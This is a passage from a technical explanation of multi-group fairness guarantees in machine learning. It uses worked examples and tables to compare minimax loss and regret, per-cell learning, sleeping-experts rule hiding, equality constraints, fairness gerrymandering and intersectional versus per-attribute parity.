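Minimising the largest loss and minimising the largest excess give the same answer here because A and B have the same standard. The two answers differ in the loan example, where the best balanced error rates are 0.40 for the under-25s and 0.38 for the self-employed.

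| What the lender minimises | Chance of approval for a shared applicant | Excess, under-25s | Excess, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 5/11 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Largest excess | 6/11 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The gap is small in this case, but minimising the largest loss does not guarantee a small excess everywhere, as Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They propose minimising the largest excess instead.

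Either way, the compromise loses the guarantee's economic meaning, that a group gains almost nothing by leaving to set up its own service. A and B could each cut their balanced error rate from 5/18 to 1/18 by leaving. People in both groups would then get two different answers, as they would from a predictor that knew which group was asking.

### Publishing the size of the conflict

Some predictor has an excess of at most ε\* on every group, by the definition of ε\*. The designer can therefore keep the original form of the guarantee and publish ε\* as its tolerance. In the 80/20 population, the designer can promise that neither group's balanced error rate will exceed 5/18. This limit is much higher than 1/18, but lower than the 1/2 that both groups would get if the predictor gave everyone the same label.

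The designer can also prove that the published figure is no higher than necessary. For every predictor, the balanced error rates of A and B add up to at least 10/18. The average excess is therefore at least 4/18, so the larger excess is too. A similar proof exists for any finite table of cells, as long as the loss is a weighted sum of mistakes. Some set of weights on the groups makes the lowest attainable weighted excess equal to ε\*, and linear programming finds these weights along with the best predictor. Anyone with the table can then check the calculation.

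The value of ε\* means little without the groups and benchmark rules used to compute it. Adding a group or a better benchmark rule can raise ε\* but never lower it, so a designer could hide a conflict by omitting groups or rules, as happened in the loan example with the original two-rule benchmark class.

A single tolerance can also be too loose for groups that have no part in the conflict. Suppose a third group, C, shares nobody with A or B. A tolerance of 2/9 for every group would allow C's loss to be 2/9 above its standard, even though the designer could meet that standard exactly. It would be better to publish separate tolerances of 2/9 for A, 2/9 for B and zero for C.

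### Dividing the groups into cells

Another option is to make the guarantee for each cell instead of each group. Cells are disjoint, so a predictor can apply the best benchmark rule in each one without conflict, whatever the loss.

In the 80/20 population, everyone in a given cell outside the overlap has the same label, so those cells are easy to classify. In the overlap, the false positive rate is p and the false negative rate is 1 − p, so their average, the balanced error rate, is 1/2 for every p.

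| Share of the overlap with label 1 | Balanced error rate, overlap | Balanced error rate, A | Balanced error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/18 |

Every row is optimal for every cell, so the cells' objectives can't be used to choose what to do with the shared people. The choice still matters a lot to A and B. A designer who promised only to serve each cell as well as possible could pick the first row and leave B at 1/2.

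If the loss were the error rate, the promise to cells would carry over to groups, because a group's error rate is a weighted average of its cells' error rates. The balanced error rate lacks this property. The overlap's balanced error rate gives equal weight to its false positive and false negative rates. But the overlap contains all of A's true 0s and only a ninth of A's true 1s, so its false positive rate equals A's, while its false negative rate has a weight of only one ninth in A's false negative rate.

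There can also be up to $2^k$ cells for k groups. In *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) compare ways of forming groups from yes-or-no attributes. With ten attributes, there are 20 groups defined by one attribute, such as women or men, and 1,024 cells defined by all ten. If a group can specify any number of attributes and leave the rest open, there are 59,049 possible groups. One of their datasets describes 1,994 neighbourhoods with 12 protected attributes. These attributes define 4,096 cells, so more than half must be empty.

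For the error rate, a learner can avoid this cost. Okoroafor considers the case where each person belongs to at most k groups and a program can list them. If each group's excess counts in proportion to the group's size, the number of labelled cases needed is of order

$$\frac{d_H + \log k + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d_H$ is the VC dimension of the benchmark class. Going from 10 groups to 20 adds only 0.7 to log k, but it multiplies the possible number of cells by 1,024.

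### Hiding a rule

Learning separately in each cell has one advantage over sleeping experts, because no group can gain for long by keeping one of its rules secret. Blum and Lykouris show the problem with an example in which one group is the whole population and the other, S, is half of it. Members of S and other people arrive alternately. The decision-maker has a rule of its own, and each group proposes one.

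| Rule | Average loss on S | Average loss on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's rule | 1 | 0 |
| Whole population's rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S's rule | 0.2 | Asleep |

If the whole population withholds its rule from the learner, the learner soon relies on S's rule for members of S. For everyone else, only the decision-maker's rule applies, and it makes no mistakes. The average loss over the whole population is then 0.1.

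The result is worse if the whole population reveals its rule. AdaNormalHedge, the sleeping-experts algorithm in the example, keeps one weight for each rule. The decision-maker's rule does so badly on S that its weight falls to zero, even though that rule is perfect for everyone else. The learner then uses the whole population's rule at least half the time outside S, and the average loss rises to at least 0.15.

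Running a separate learner in each cell fixes this. The learner outside S compares rules only by their losses there, so it comes to favor the decision-maker's rule, and the average loss is 0.1 without any rule being hidden. Blum and Lykouris prove that this works in general. They use multiplicative weights, an older method whose average loss in each cell ends up almost equal to that of the best rule there. Hiding a rule never improves the best one available, so a group gains no lasting advantage from it in any cell.

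The proof applies only to losses that count each mistake equally. Suppose that 51% of the shared people in the 80/20 population had label 1, and that A proposed one rule labelling the overlap 0 and another labelling it 1. If B's only rule labelled the overlap 0, a learner that counted mistakes would choose A's second rule, giving A a balanced error rate of 1/2. A could lower that rate to about 0.06 by hiding the second rule.

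Separate learners also become inefficient when there are many cells. Blum and Lykouris posed the open problem of finding an efficient algorithm that both meets the multi-group guarantee and gives groups no reason to hide rules.

### Requiring equality instead

A designer could also give up on matching each group's best rule and instead require some quantity to be equal across groups. Such requirements can always be met, however the groups overlap. If everyone gets the same label, the share of people with that label is the same in every group, and so are the false positive and false negative rates. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to ensure that its algorithm always has at least one acceptable classifier to find.

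Making a quantity equal across the two groups reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on which quantity it is. In the 80/20 population, let a, b and p be the shares of people in A only, in B only and in both groups who get label 1. The false positive rate is p in A and (8b + p)/9 in B, so the rates are equal only if b = p. The false negative rates are equal only if a = p. The share of people who get label 1 is 0.8a + 0.2p in A and 0.8b + 0.2p in B, so the shares are equal only if a = b.

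| What must be equal in A and B | Fewest mistakes among 1,800 people | Balanced error rate, A | Balanced error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | Depends on p | Depends on p |
| False positive rate | 100 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| False negative rate | 100 | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Share with label 1 | 900 | Depends on a and p | Depends on a and p |
| Both error rates | 900 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Requiring equal false positive rates does not reduce accuracy, but the best predictor that meets this requirement is A's own rule, which leaves B at 1/2. Equalising both rates forces a = b = p, so everyone has the same chance of getting label 1, regardless of their features. Rothblum and Yona warn that as the collection of groups grows, trivial predictions may be the only way to achieve equality, and in this population two groups are enough for that to happen.

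Requiring equal error rates can do just as much harm if one group is much harder to predict than another. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if a group and everyone outside it have the same average loss, the overall average loss is at least the lowest the group can attain. Requiring equal error rates for A and B changes nothing, since both already have an error rate of 10%. But the lowest possible error rate is 50% in the overlap and zero for everyone else. Requiring equal error rates for the overlap and everyone else would therefore raise the overall error rate from 5.6% to at least 50%, without helping anyone in the overlap.

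### Equal by attribute but not in combination

A classifier can also treat overlapping groups equally overall while treating subgroups within them very unequally. Kearns and colleagues describe a population divided equally by race and by gender, with the two attributes independent. A classifier gives label 1 to Black men and white women, and 0 to everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
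| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can give label 1 to half the people of each race and half the people of each gender without giving it to any Black women. If the true labels are random and independent of race and gender, the false positive rate is also one half for each race and each gender, but zero for Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and in their experiments on real data, standard learning methods produced similar violations.

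One remedy is to require near-equality in a very large collection of groups, including combinations of attributes, with each group's gap from the overall rate multiplied by its share of the population. In the example, Black women are 25% of the population and have a gap of 0.5, which gives 0.125. This weighting keeps the data requirement manageable. Covering all combinations of d attributes with a tolerance of ε requires on the order of d/ε² cases, or 8,000 for 20 attributes and a tolerance of 0.05, leaving out constants. But the weighting also protects small groups less, as it does in multicalibration.

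Finding a violation can still take a lot of computing. If a classifier assigns label 1 to a group at a different rate than it does overall, then membership in the group helps predict the classifier's decisions, so searching for such a group is itself a learning problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that this problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple collections of groups, though ordinary learning methods worked well enough in their experiments.

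A designer also cannot demand equal error rates for every conceivable group. If someone can define groups after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

### Two prices for equality

Equality in every cell rules out gerrymandering, but it can reduce accuracy more than equality by attribute does. Yang and colleagues give an example with three independent attributes, each present in half the population. Half of all people have label 1, and among them the attributes are also independent, but each is present in 60%. Each attribute a person has therefore multiplies the probability of label 1 by 1.2, and each one they lack multiplies it by 0.8.

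| Attributes present | Share of the population | True share with label 1 | Given label 1, equal in every cell | Given label 1, equal by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 0.864 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Two | 3/8 | 0.576 | 0.384 | 0.576 |
| One | 3/8 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.256 | 0.384 | 0.656 |
| Overall error | | | 0.148 | 0.100 |

The error in a cell is the difference between the share given label 1 and the share whose true label is 1. For a given share labeled 1, even a predictor that knows everyone's true label can't have a lower error. Equality in every cell requires giving label 1 at the same rate in all eight cells. The lowest overall error is then 0.148, which any rate from 0.384 to 0.576 achieves.

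Equality by attribute requires only that the predictor assign label 1 equally often to people with and without each attribute. The best predictor under this requirement makes mistakes in only two cells, people with all three attributes and people with none, with an error rate of 0.4 in each. People with all three are the most likely to have label 1 and people with none the least likely, yet the predictor assigns it less often to people with all three. Under equality in every cell, a common rate of 0.56 would keep the error rate in each cell at or below 0.304. Equality by attribute therefore allows a lower overall error, but it gives a quarter of the population a higher error rate than this common rate would.

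If every cell has the same rate, so does every group made up of those cells, because a group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. Yang and colleagues prove this for a broad class of fairness measures. The reverse isn't true, since groups can have the same rate even when the rates in their cells differ, as in the race and gender example.

In practice, a designer can check equality only in cells with enough people. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that ignoring the smaller cells can leave single attributes unprotected. Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 people evenly into 1,024 cells. Each cell has about ten people, so a rule that ignored cells with fewer than 50 would ignore them all, even though each attribute applies to 5,000 people.

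Kim and colleagues therefore require similar predictions both in the larger cells and for each attribute separately. The uncertainty in their measure of unfairness depends mainly on the size of the smallest group on the list and grows only slowly with the number of groups, so a designer can add many large overlapping groups without needing much more data. On benchmark datasets, their method did better than earlier ones, especially when there were many attributes and most cells were tiny.

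The law may leave this choice to the designer. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but does not specify how to measure them. A provider could therefore report equal rates by race and by gender without checking any combination of the two.
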